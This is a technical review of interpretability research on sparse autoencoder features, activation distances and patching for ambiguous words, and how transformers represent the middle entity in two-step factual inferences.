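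Minegishi and colleagues also found that GPT-2's activations for two senses of a word point in similar directions, while the SAE's lists of feature strengths differ more. They concluded that the network distinguishes the senses poorly. But activations that point in similar directions can still be easy to separate. Ait Hou and Hwa's classifier, for example, usually chose the right sense from all the neurons in a GPT-2 layer, although the task was different. A poor PS-Eval score is therefore probably better evidence about the dictionary, or about relying on its most active feature, than about the network.

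### Why a dictionary should sometimes merge concepts

Hedging looks like a failure of training, but it can be the best solution to the problem that an SAE has to solve. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, published in May, describe SAEs by three quantities. The rate is the average number of active features, and the distortion is the average squared reconstruction error. The third is an index of polysemanticity:

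*P* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (1 − maxₗ cos²(*d*ᵢ, *v*ₗ))

Here *m* is the number of features, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *v*ₗ is the true direction of concept *l*. A feature that matches one concept exactly adds 0 to the sum. A feature halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of 0.71 with each, which is 0.5 when squared, so it adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A dictionary with one feature of each kind has an index of 0.25. Outside synthetic benchmarks nobody knows the true directions, so the index can't be calculated for a real network.

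A stricter limit on any one of the three quantities can never improve the best achievable value of another, because it only removes SAEs from the set one can choose from. Whether the best value gets worse, and by how much, depends on which concepts occur together.

Suppose a dictionary has two features to describe which of salt, pepper and sugar a recipe contains, and both may be active at once. Pepper never appears without salt. The best dictionary with one meaning per feature leaves out pepper, the least common ingredient. The alternative has one feature for "salt and pepper", which activates only when both are present, and one for sugar. The table shows how many ingredients each dictionary gets wrong:

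| Ingredients | Probability | "Salt", "sugar" | "Salt and pepper", "sugar" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt and pepper | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| Salt only | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Salt and sugar | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| Sugar only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average error | | 0.35 | 0.15 |

Merging reduces the error by 0.20. In general, if *i* is the omitted concept, *j* is the one it might merge with and *k* is the third, merging is better when

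*p*ᵢⱼ + *p*ᵢⱼₖ > *p*ⱼ + *p*ⱼₖ

where *p*ᵢⱼ is the probability that exactly *i* and *j* are present, and so on. In the example this is 0.30 + 0.05 > 0.10 + 0.05. The left side is the probability of the cases that merging gets right and the clean dictionary gets wrong, and the right side is the reverse.

Adding a third feature wouldn't necessarily help. If only two features may be active at once, a dictionary with separate features for salt, pepper and sugar misses one ingredient in the 5 percent of recipes that contain all three. A dictionary with features for "salt and pepper", "salt without pepper" and "sugar" can represent every recipe, but it replaces the smaller dictionary's hedging with absorption.

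Mencattini and colleagues emphasise that the inequality concerns how often concepts occur together, not whether they are correlated. Earlier work on hedging had suggested that correlation was the condition. Two independent concepts that are each present in 80 percent of inputs occur together in 64 percent, which can be enough to make merging worthwhile. If each is present in 10 percent, they occur together in only 1 percent, which isn't enough. Concepts this rare must be strongly correlated for merging to be worthwhile, so correlation is still a useful warning sign for them.

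The calculation makes several simplifying assumptions. Each concept is either present or absent, and the concepts' directions are perpendicular, which is impossible under superposition, when a network has more concepts than dimensions. The SAE has no offsets. Every feature is an exact sum of whole concepts, whereas real SAEs can mix concepts in unequal proportions, as in the feature that turned by 17 degrees. For dictionaries with one meaning per feature, the encoder and decoder use the same directions, though the researchers prove that this loses nothing in their setting. The inequality is best understood as an explanation of why merging happens, since nobody can use it to predict which concepts a real dictionary will merge.

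Salt and pepper have perpendicular directions in this example, so the activations distinguish them perfectly. An auditor who saw only the merged feature might still conclude that the network confuses them.

### An audit of the usual metrics

Nobody can calculate the index for real networks, so researchers use substitute metrics. One is automated interpretation, in which a language model writes an explanation of a feature and the score reflects how well the explanation predicts when the feature activates. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine substitute metrics against their theory, using published results for SAEs trained on Gemma. They expect one SAE to be more polysemantic than another if it is at least as good on both rate and distortion, and better on one of them. They counted how often each metric ordered such pairs the other way round.

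A metric unrelated to polysemanticity should contradict the prediction about half the time. Automated interpretation contradicted it for 89 percent of the pairs of TopK SAEs and 99 percent of the pairs of ReLU SAEs. A metric based on probing with a few features did best on TopK SAEs, at 35 percent, but contradicted the prediction for 71 percent of the ReLU pairs. Only a measure of feature splitting stayed below half for both types, at 44 and 41 percent, so no metric clearly passed.

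Passing the audit would not have proved that a metric measures polysemanticity, because matching the prediction is only a necessary condition. Failing is not conclusive either, because the theorem is about the best SAEs achievable under given limits, while the audit compares actual trained SAEs. A poorly trained SAE can be worse in all three respects, so even a perfect metric would rank some pairs contrary to the prediction.

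A higher score for automated interpretation means that a feature is *more* interpretable, and the paper doesn't say whether the researchers reversed such scores before comparing them. If they didn't, the result for automated interpretation would support the theory. Until this is clear, the audit is a reason to distrust rankings based on any one metric, but only a weak reason to think automated interpretation is worse than the other metrics.

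### Whether two dictionaries agree

Training two SAEs on the same activations helps show how much the features depend on the dictionary, because the network stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They paired the features of the two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, 30 percent were shared. In the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features, 42 percent were. After nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in one dictionary had not appeared in any of the others.

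ReLU SAEs agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Many of the unshared features still had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary was almost unrelated. An auditor who trained only one SAE could easily miss a feature like this. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activations, not a complete list of the features a model uses.

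In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and got a more encouraging result. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75 percent of the other dictionaries. The figures aren't directly comparable, partly because this study used a smaller dictionary and a looser definition of a match. Most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared were rarer and more often responded to fragments of words, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions.

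Together, these unstable features covered much the same part of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. A five-dimensional space, for example, has infinitely many sets of five perpendicular axes, and different runs can produce different sets. In such cases the network has a stable structure but no unique way to divide it into single features, so the question of what one of those features means may have no useful answer.

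Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, adds the consequences standard to these comparisons of direction. Li removed one SAE's feature from an image model, separately removed the matching feature from another SAE, and compared how each removal changed the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the first. Between 12 and 70 percent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches or replaced one SAE with another whose directions were random.

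Matching directions can have different effects because the features may activate in different places. Li measures the mismatch at the layer itself as

1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

where *c* is the cosine between the directions, *ρ* measures how well the features' strengths agree across different parts of the images, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions and overall strengths are identical but *ρ* is only 0.5, the mismatch is 1, as large as if the second feature did nothing at all. Predicting a pass whenever the mismatch was at most 0.25 gave the wrong answer for no more than 1.3 percent of pairs in the first tests. An auditor can therefore screen features cheaply before running the rest of the network.

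Disagreement between SAEs trained on one network can't show that the network's concepts are unstable. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve physics equations, found an average cosine of about 0.35 between matched features from different SAEs, but its measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable even across separately trained networks. Agreement between SAEs is also limited evidence, because every run minimises the same quantity on the same data. If the best solution merges salt and pepper into one feature, most runs will probably find it, even if the network keeps the two concepts apart.

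### Current views on using SAEs

Researchers still disagree about how much to expect from SAEs. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue for training larger ones. They assume that activations are sums of a few "atomic" features from a very large set. They prove that, under suitable conditions, SAEs of increasing size should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. Splitting should then be temporary, with the general concept returning once the dictionary has room for both it and its parts.

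The researchers tested this on two models that turn each text into a single list of numbers for tasks such as search. About 70 percent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had about 131,000 features. But some general features for geography, species and word prefixes disappeared at middle sizes and came back at larger ones. When the researchers trained SAEs on different collections of text, the SAEs shared between 26 and 59 percent of their features.

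These results are compatible with the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found, because a large dictionary can contain a stable core of common features along with many rarer ones that vary from run to run. But a feature that persists can still have more than one meaning, and the theory depends on choosing the right level of sparsity, as the recipe example suggests. The tests also don't show that the features play the same role in a language model's reasoning.

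A probe is usually better than an SAE for detecting a concept the auditor can already name. Chanin and colleagues cite two studies in which SAEs did worse than simpler methods at detecting known concepts, including one where linear probes did better with very few labelled examples. SAEs are more useful for suggesting concepts the auditor hadn't considered. Before relying on an SAE feature, the auditor should look for cases where it should activate but doesn't, since a list of its strongest activations would never reveal absorption. Training several SAEs of different sizes helps identify features that depend on a particular run or size.

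Peng and colleagues point out that even a very large dictionary can't separate two concepts that always occur together in its training data. If every recipe had either both salt and pepper or neither, a single feature would describe the pair perfectly. The auditor would have to find or write recipes with only one of them, train the SAE on those too, and then check whether the network treats the two ingredients differently.

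## Comparing one word in two contexts

PS-Eval compares two uses of a word through an SAE's dictionary, so a fault in the dictionary can look like a fault in the network. An auditor can instead compare the network's activations for the two uses directly, without the dictionary. The auditor can measure how far apart the activations are, or substitute one for the other (activation patching) and see whether the output changes.

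### Distance and substitution

The usual measure of distance between two activations *a* and *b* is the cosine distance, 1 − cos(*a*, *b*), which runs from 0 for the same direction to 2 for opposite directions. To compare outputs, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions of the next word:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*ᵢ ln(*P*ᵢ / *Q*ᵢ)

Here *P*ᵢ is the probability of word *i* in the first context and *Q*ᵢ its probability in the second. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical, and it has no upper limit.

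Suppose a model's activation for "bank" is (10, 1) in a text about savings and (10, −1) in a text about rivers. The cosine distance is 1 − 99/101, or about 0.02, so the two activations point in almost the same direction. Suppose also that only "loan" or "erosion" can come next. The model's score for "loan" is three times the second coordinate, and its score for "erosion" is the negative of that. "Loan" then has a probability of 99.75 percent in the first text and 0.25 percent in the second, and the KL divergence between the two predictions is about 6. The first coordinate largely determines the cosine distance but has no effect on the prediction.

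Two activations can also point in nearly opposite directions and lead to exactly the same prediction, as (10, 1) and (−10, 1) do. Their cosine distance is 1.98, close to the maximum of 2.

### Ambiguous words in three models

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (August 2026), Scott, Pat and Liesaputra used both methods on GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-32B, which range from 117 million to 32 billion parameters. They chose homonyms such as "bank", whose meanings are unrelated, and polysemes such as "mouse", whose newer meaning grew out of an older one. They tested each model on 156 to 167 sentence pairs for homonyms and 86 to 94 for polysemes.

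The researchers measured the distance between a word's two activations at every layer. They also got a prediction from every layer using the logit lens, which converts a layer's activation into next-word probabilities as if it came from the last layer. In a separate experiment with fewer pairs, they swapped the word's activation from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next words matched those of the sentence the activation came from. The table shows the results for homonyms. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models, and the overlaps cover swaps in both directions.

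| Model | Distance: early | Middle | Late | Overlap after swap: early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The distance rose and then partly fell in all three models, while the KL divergence kept rising. In GPT-2, for example, the mean divergence went from 2.1 in early layers to 10.7 and then 16.5. The polysemes showed the same pattern. Scott and colleagues conclude that the models keep the distinction between senses in late layers, but in a form that cosine distance measures poorly. If so, search systems that compare late-layer activations may miss distinctions that the model uses.

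They also write that predictions differed most where the activations were closest together, but their figures don't quite support this. In GPT-2 and Qwen, the late activations were further apart than the early ones, and in Qwen's last layer the distance went back up to 0.50.

Growing confidence probably accounts for part of the rise in KL divergence. If all the scores in the "bank" example doubled, the divergence would rise from 6 to about 12, although the top-scoring word for each text would not change. Some late predictions in Llama and Qwen were nearly certain, so even one disagreement raises the divergence a lot.

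The choice of sentences also matters. The researchers kept a pair only if the KL divergence between its predictions was above 0.5, or above 1 for the swaps. This filter is reasonable for studying how a model tells senses apart, but it removes the pairs where a model failed to do so, which are the ones an auditor most wants to find.

### Clues that come too late

All three are decoder-only models, which process text from left to right, so the activation for a word can't depend on anything after it. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, warn that the activation for a word early in a sentence reflects less context. If the word's two activations are close together, this may be because the words that distinguish its meanings come later.

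One of Scott and colleagues' pairs is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". The sentences are identical up to and including "pen", so the two activations for "pen" must be identical at every layer. The distance between them is zero, and so is the divergence between the predictions made at that word. The pairs for "cast" ("They have a cast for acting" and "for healing") and "crane" ("The crane waded" and "The crane lifted") have the same problem. In other pairs, only one sentence is uninformative. For example, in "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank".

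The paper describes reading the activations at the ambiguous word and converting those same activations into predictions. But the "pen" pair passed the test for different predictions in all three models, which would be impossible if the test had used predictions made at "pen", before the clue to its meaning. The test must have used later predictions, perhaps from the end of the sentence. The study therefore seems to have selected some pairs using predictions made after the clue, but measured their activations before it.

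*Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) looked at modal verbs such as "must", which can express a duty or a conclusion. On the datasets where the senses were hardest to tell apart, left-to-right models did worse than models that read the whole sentence at once. The researchers attribute this to the words after the verb, which a left-to-right model has not yet read when it processes the verb.

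*RSD* (2026) compared GPT-2's activations at an ambiguous verb with those at the end of the sentence, using pairs that people had labelled as having the same or different senses. For "make", the study's measure of distance averaged 0.23 for same-sense pairs and 0.82 for different-sense pairs at the verb, but 0.41 and 0.50 at the end. For "drive" and "stay", the senses separated better at the end, though there were few same-sense pairs. For "play", the senses did not separate at either position. For "break", same-sense pairs were further apart (0.48) than different-sense pairs (0.32) at the end of the sentence. An auditor who reads only one position could reach the wrong conclusion about several of these verbs.

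### How far a late swap must succeed

The swaps look like stronger evidence than the distances because swapping changes the model's output. Their strength depends on where the researchers read that output, which the paper doesn't state.

A swap replaces a word's whole activation at one layer. Suppose researchers then read the next-word prediction at that same word. If the swap happens at the end of the last layer, the prediction depends only on the swapped activation, so it must match the source sentence's prediction exactly. If the swap happens a few layers earlier, the receiving sentence can still influence the prediction, but only through what the remaining layers add. We should therefore expect an overlap close to 100 percent for almost any two sentences, whether or not the word changes its meaning.

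If they read the prediction at the end of a longer sentence, late swaps should fail, because few or no layers are left to carry information from the swapped word to the end. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) found this when a Llama model did sums with days of the week. Swapping the activation of the starting day had no effect after about layers 15 to 17, and from about layer 18 the answer was already at the last position.

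Scott and colleagues almost certainly read the predictions at the swapped word, because their swaps became *more* effective in late layers. That would make the 95 percent mostly a consequence of the design. Their second measure supports this. It is the KL divergence between the new prediction and the receiving sentence's original one, divided by the divergence between the new prediction and the source's. In late layers this ratio was in the hundreds or above 1,000, and they note that it becomes infinite when the new prediction is identical to the source's, as it must be after a swap at the very end. Swapping the activations of every word at once would not fix this, and *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) swapped only one position because a swap at all positions is uninformative.

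Swaps in the middle layers are more informative. In Qwen, they left at least 15 layers in which the model could have restored the receiving sentence's own reading, but 66 to 69 percent of the top predictions still matched the source. The early-layer figures of 23 to 24 percent may show no effect, since the researchers allowed the two sentences to share up to 40 percent of their top predictions before any swap.

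Even a successful middle-layer swap might transfer something other than the word's sense. In the pair "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards", the activation for "arm" could encode whether the word is a noun or a verb, and that alone would change which words are likely to come next. The experiment lacks swaps between sentences that use "arm" in the same sense but continue differently. If those swaps worked equally well, the original result would be weak evidence that the activation carries the word's meaning.

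An auditor could borrow checks from other studies. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) also swapped words that were the same in both prompts, to see whether position or some other side effect of swapping could change the answer by itself. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) shows why an auditor should be suspicious of uniform success. In one of its models, swaps fully restored the right answer at every layer, including the earliest. The researchers traced this to an indexing error that had inserted almost finished activations everywhere.

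### What the distances leave open

Scott and colleagues ran one control for the distances, in Llama only. They took sentences such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and measured the distance between each repeated word's two representations. The median distances in early, middle and late layers were 0.11, 0.22 and 0.19, compared with 0.48, 0.55 and 0.48 for homonyms. Changing a word's position or grammatical role among the same words is therefore not enough to explain the larger distances for homonyms.

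The difference in meaning may not explain the differences in activations. The reordered sentences share nearly all their words, while "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief" share almost none. The activations for an unambiguous word might differ just as much between two unrelated sentences.

The control also casts some doubt on whether the rise and fall reflects ambiguity. "Cat" means the same thing in both sentences, yet its distances rise in the middle layers and then partly fall, just as the homonyms' do. The gap between the two medians is largest in the early layers, at 0.37, and shrinks to 0.32 and then 0.29. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* found a similar shape when it compared a model processing right and wrong answers, so the shape may be due more to how these networks process text in general than to ambiguity. Scott and colleagues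 argue against a purely geometric explanation, because earlier research found that arbitrary activations are most alike in the middle layers. Their point is fair for arbitrary words, but it doesn't explain the reordered sentences.

Marques and colleagues' toolkit has a measure that builds in the missing comparison. It collects many occurrences of a word from two subject areas, such as "current" in articles on electricity and on finance, and calculates for each occurrence the silhouette score

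(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* is the average distance to the other occurrences in its own area and *b* the average distance to those in the other area. If the two senses in Qwen are 0.42 apart and occurrences of the same sense are 0.10 apart, the score is 0.76. If occurrences of the same sense are 0.40 apart, it is only 0.05. Scott and colleagues' figures are compatible with both. The manual describes the instrument without reporting results, and it treats the subject of an article as a stand-in for the sense of the word. "Water" might therefore get a high score when the areas are chemistry and cookery, although its meaning hardly changes.

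Artificial words can remove doubt about which sense is present. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) trained small models on texts in which they had merged pairs of words. "Structure" and "marmelade" became "structalade", and "mango" and "papaya" became "papango". The models' activations separated the two uses of words like "structalade" but not those of words like "papango". Whether the second result is a fault depends on the task, since a model could write many recipes without distinguishing the two fruits.

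### Scoring a word by the signs of its coordinates

One can compare each occurrence of a word with a concept instead of comparing two occurrences with each other. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (June 2026) do this in *The Signs Were Always There* without training a probe or a dictionary. Their method keeps only the sign of each coordinate in an activation.

They first run the model on each word or word fragment in its vocabulary, one at a time. For a concept such as animals, they then use up to 50 example words to look for coordinates whose signs distinguish the examples from the rest of the vocabulary. If a coordinate is positive for a share *p* of the examples and a share *q* of everything else, its score is (1 + |*p* − *q*|) / 2. A coordinate that is positive for 90 percent of the animals and 30 percent of the rest scores 0.8, which is above the 0.75 cutoff for selection. The score for a new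 occurrence of a word is the share of the selected coordinates that have the expected sign.

Nalagatla and colleagues tested ambiguous words that have one sense belonging to a concept and one that doesn't. The concept's score should be higher when the word is used in the first sense. It was higher in 56 of 69 cases in one model, and in 57 of 69, 33 of 40 and 48 of 70 in the others, which is 69 to 83 percent, where chance would be 50. The average margins were narrow, with 1.5 to 4.4 percent more of the coordinates matching. The researchers picked the cutoff for this test that gave the best separation in each model, though they report that the results were stable over a range of cutoffs.

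This is decent evidence that the activations carry some information about the word's sense, but the score may also reflect the topic. If "bat" looks more like an animal after a sentence about caves, "stone" might too. Testing unambiguous words in the same contexts would show how much of the margin comes from the surrounding text.

The study also found that about 42 percent of coordinates flipped from their concept's usual sign when words appeared in running text. These coordinates were mostly small, and the method could still detect the concept. Evidently, an activation can change in many places while the word keeps its meaning.

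### Comparing groups of sentences

Distances can mislead in the other direction when an auditor compares whole groups of texts. Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, published in September, averaged the final-layer activations of each sentence and compared groups of 100 sentences. They divided the average distance between groups by the average distance within them, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. For the two language models they tested, the ratios were:

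| Groups compared | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 | 1.487 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 | 1.505 |
| Hateful and non-hateful tweets | 1.012 | 1.012 |

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separation weakens as the distinction becomes less clear to people. The collapse in separation for hate speech fits this conclusion, but BERT separated the two branches of computer science slightly better than it separated computer science from Shakespeare. The comparison is also uneven, because the academic groups differ in vocabulary and style, while all the tweets are about the same election.

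The researchers then checked whether the groups differed in the spread of their activations, even if their averages coincided. The spread clearly differed between the academic groups. For the tweets, the difference was marginal in GPT-OSS (*p* = 0.025) and not significant in BERT (*p* = 0.130). Adding an instruction to classify each tweet didn't help.

A ratio of 1.012 is possible even if the models represent the distinction perfectly. For example, activations could have 168 coordinates, one of which is 1 for hateful tweets and −1 for the others, while the remaining 167 are 1 or −1 at random. The average cosine distance is then 167/168 within a group and 169/168 between groups, which gives a ratio of 1.012. A probe that read the one informative coordinate would still classify every tweet correctly. The second test would also miss the distinction, because the spread would be the same in both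 groups. Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that poor separation doesn't rule out successful classification.

### A rule for the auditor

The distance between two occurrences of a word doesn't prove whether they differ in meaning. When Scott and colleagues disabled single layers of Llama, the distance between a word's two senses typically fell by only 4 to 14 percent, while the difference in predictions fell by 95 to 100 percent. Disabling a layer is a crude intervention, but someone who monitored only the distance would have thought that little had changed.

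Substitution is the better test because it shows whether the network treats the two activations alike, but only for the outputs measured. If a model has a single representation for weight and mass, swapping it between a sentence about a heavy cart and one about a cart that is hard to push might leave every prediction unchanged. This would show that the two are interchangeable in those sentences. Whether they should be interchangeable depends on what the model has to work out. To predict how a cart behaves on the Moon, it must distinguish them, because the cart weighs less there but has the same mass.

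An auditor testing for a difference in meaning should therefore put the clue before the ambiguous word, include pairs where the word has the same sense in both contexts, and make the swap in an early or middle layer. The output being measured should come later in the text and depend on the sense, such as the answer to whether this bank lends money. In the most demanding version, the auditor makes the swap inside an inference where the word has to connect two premises.

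## Checking the middle term of a two-step inference

Suppose a language model has learned that Ann's mother is Beth and that Beth's birthplace is Delhi. If someone asks for the birthplace of Ann's mother, the model should answer "Delhi". The inference goes from *a* (Ann) to *b* (Beth) and from *b* to *c* (Delhi), with Beth as the middle term, or bridge entity. The question doesn't name Beth, so a model that answers without first writing "Beth" has to form an internal representation of her in the first step and use it in the second. An auditor can check whether the second step can use the representation that the first step produces.

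Models often get both facts right separately but fail to combine them. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two fairly old models on questions with two to four steps, and separately on each required fact. When Llama 3 8B got every fact right, it still failed 41 percent of two-step questions and 59 percent of those with three or four steps. By the same measure, GPT-J failed 56, 73 and 81 percent of questions with two, three and four steps. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) describes a model that could name a person's friend and give the friend's birthday, but almost never gave the birthday of "X's friend" when X belonged to a held-out group.

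The problem also occurs in models other than transformers. In *Holographic Memory for Zero-Shot Compositional Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs* (2026), two versions of a quite different kind of model usually ranked a correct bridge entity first, but their final answers were close to chance.

These failures resemble Lois Lane's failure to infer that one of her co-workers can fly. Fragmentation would explain them, but so would several other faults.

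### Swapping the bridge entity

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (August 2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts linking 2,000 entities through 200 relations. They also trained it on 273,600 two-step questions, all built from 95 percent of the facts. The network learned the other 5 percent only as single facts, never as part of a two-step question. I'll call these "isolated" facts and the rest "practised" facts.

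To find the bridge entity, the researchers used the logit lens. By layer 5, the activation at the first relation ("mother") strongly predicted the bridge entity. In later layers, the answer began to appear at the second relation ("birthplace"). They therefore took the layer 5 activation at the first relation as the network's representation of the bridge entity, and tested it by entity patching. With names in place of their symbols, the procedure is:

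1. Take a two-step question from the training data, such as the birthplace of Ann's mother.
2. Find another fact that leads to the same bridge entity, such as that Carl's boss is Beth.
3. Run the network on "Carl's boss" and copy the layer 5 activation at "boss".
4. Run the two-step question, and paste the copy over the layer 5 activation at "mother".
5. Check whether the network still answers "Delhi".

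If it does, the second step can use Beth-as-Carl's-boss in place of Beth-as-Ann's-mother. But the network could pass even if this isn't true. Early in training, the answer might already have reached "birthplace" before layer 5, so the researchers also replaced the activation there with one from a question that had a different answer. The network might also ignore the patched position. To rule this out, they overwrote the bridge representation with random numbers (Gaussian noise), and accuracy dropped.

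At first, most swaps failed, and the network could answer only the two-step questions it had memorised. Swaps from practised facts started to work at about the time the network began to answer new questions built from practised facts. Later, swaps from isolated facts did too, and the network began to answer questions whose *first* step was an isolated fact. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network generalises once its representations of the same entity in different contexts become aligned.

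However, the match between swaps and accuracy results partly from the experiment's design. A transformer that reads from left to right computes the same activation at "boss" whatever comes next. Pasting that activation into Ann's question is therefore almost the same as asking for the birthplace of Carl's boss, so both curves largely measure the same ability.

The geometry of activations gives more independent evidence. Ye, Yao and colleagues found in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) that, in a similar network, activations for the same bridge entity clustered more closely in direction as accuracy on new questions rose. In larger networks and on three-step questions, the clusters formed early and accuracy rose later. They conclude that clustering is necessary for generalisation but not sufficient.

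Ye and colleagues also used a stricter swap, pasting in a different bridge entity. If Dora replaces Beth, the network should answer with Dora's birthplace. Neither original question has this answer, so the swap can't succeed by copying an almost finished prediction, as late swaps between ambiguous words could. The swap worked mainly in the middle layers at the first relation.

During the memorisation stage these swaps almost never worked, although for practised facts the logit lens already recovered the right bridge entity from the activation 92 percent of the time. An auditor who only read the activation would have found the middle term before the network could reason with it.

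### Why unfamiliar second steps fail

Zhang and colleagues' network almost never correctly answered a question whose *second* step was an isolated fact, even after 3.5 million training steps. It had learned the fact, and the swaps had shown that it could use its bridge representations with practised facts. The researchers trace the failure to where the network looks facts up.

When the model is asked for Beth's birthplace, the lower layers look up Delhi, and the upper layers only have to output it. When it is asked for the birthplace of Ann's mother, the lower layers find Beth, and the upper layers have to look up her birthplace. Training on two-step questions taught the upper layers to do this for practised facts but not for isolated ones.

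Experiments that block the flow of information between positions support this account. When the researchers kept information at the earlier position from reaching the last relation in layers 6 to 8, the network still answered most single-fact questions correctly, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Blocking the same flow in the lower layers had the opposite effect. The researchers also trained the upper layers on the isolated facts, using internal activations instead of words as input. Accuracy on unfamiliar second steps rose substantially, although this extra training included no two-step questions about those facts.

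The network therefore seems to represent Beth in one form when it reads her name and in another when it works out that she is Ann's mother. The cosine between the bridge entity's activations at layers 1 and 5 was about zero. For isolated facts, later layers evidently couldn't convert one form into the other, so the concept was fragmented. The extra training mostly attached a second copy of each fact to the form that lacked it, rather than joining the two forms.

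### What looping changed

A looped network applies the same layers more than once. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that both steps could use one store of facts. The cosine between the two forms of the bridge entity rose from about 0 to 0.81, and accuracy improved wherever an isolated fact was involved:

| First step | Second step | Standard | Looped |
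|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | about 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

An appendix to the same paper gives lower figures for the looped network, 80 percent in the second row and 60 percent in the last. On questions in ordinary language, a looped network scored 79 percent when only the second fact was isolated and 66 percent when both were.

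Looping isn't always enough. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), a study from November, found that a plain looped network never answered more than 1.2 percent of unfamiliar questions correctly. The test was harder than the August study's because its bridge entities had never been bridges in any training question. The network also trained on only two to four two-step questions per fact, compared with about seven in August.

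Their own design, Baton, converts the first pass's prediction back into the predicted entity's ordinary input embedding before the second pass. When they trained it only to predict answers, two of its three variants answered almost every unfamiliar question. They then trained a version that gave the second pass the hidden activation without converting it. It scored at most 3 percent, although its first pass still identified the right bridge entity for at least 99.9 percent of questions. I think this is the clearest evidence in these studies that the form of the middle term matters, because the information about the entity was the same in both versions.

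A network can have the correct middle term in the right form and still reach the wrong conclusion. When Zhang and Chen trained one Baton variant to predict every word, as language models do, its accuracy on unfamiliar questions peaked at 78 percent on average and then fell to 49 percent. Late in training, the network still answered every single-fact question and usually found the right bridge entity. Inserting the true bridge entity's embedding raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points. The second step itself had gone wrong, and the researchers don't know why. An auditor's good result for one version of a network may therefore not hold after further training.

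### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, mostly trained networks on single facts alone. This teaches a network to output "Beth" after "Ann's mother" and "Delhi" after "Beth's birthplace". Nothing in the training forces Beth as an output to match Beth as an input, so the network could treat them as two unrelated symbols and still get every training example right.

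To test for a match, the researchers copied the activation at the end of "Ann's mother" and pasted it over "Beth" in "Beth's birthplace". The network never produced the right answer. They then added one kind of training example, which they call an identity bridge, in which each bridge entity is both the input and the correct output, so that "Beth" leads to "Beth".

In the simplest setting, with only one first relation, networks of several designs then answered almost all two-step questions correctly, though they had seen none in training. When only some of the bridge entities had identity examples, accuracy was close to the share that had them. Accuracy fell as the number of first relations rose from one to nine. Starting with smaller weights, or penalising large weights more heavily, restored much of the lost accuracy.

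This looks like a cure for fragmentation, but a network can also benefit from identity examples without using the middle term at all. The researchers show this with a one-layer network in which each input word adds a fixed set of scores to the possible outputs. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Input word | Beth | Eve | Delhi | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| mother | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
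| birthplace | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

"Delhi" has the highest total, so the network answers correctly. Without "birthplace" it would answer "Beth", which is also correct. But without "mother" it would still answer "Delhi", because the word "Ann" itself favours Delhi over Oslo.

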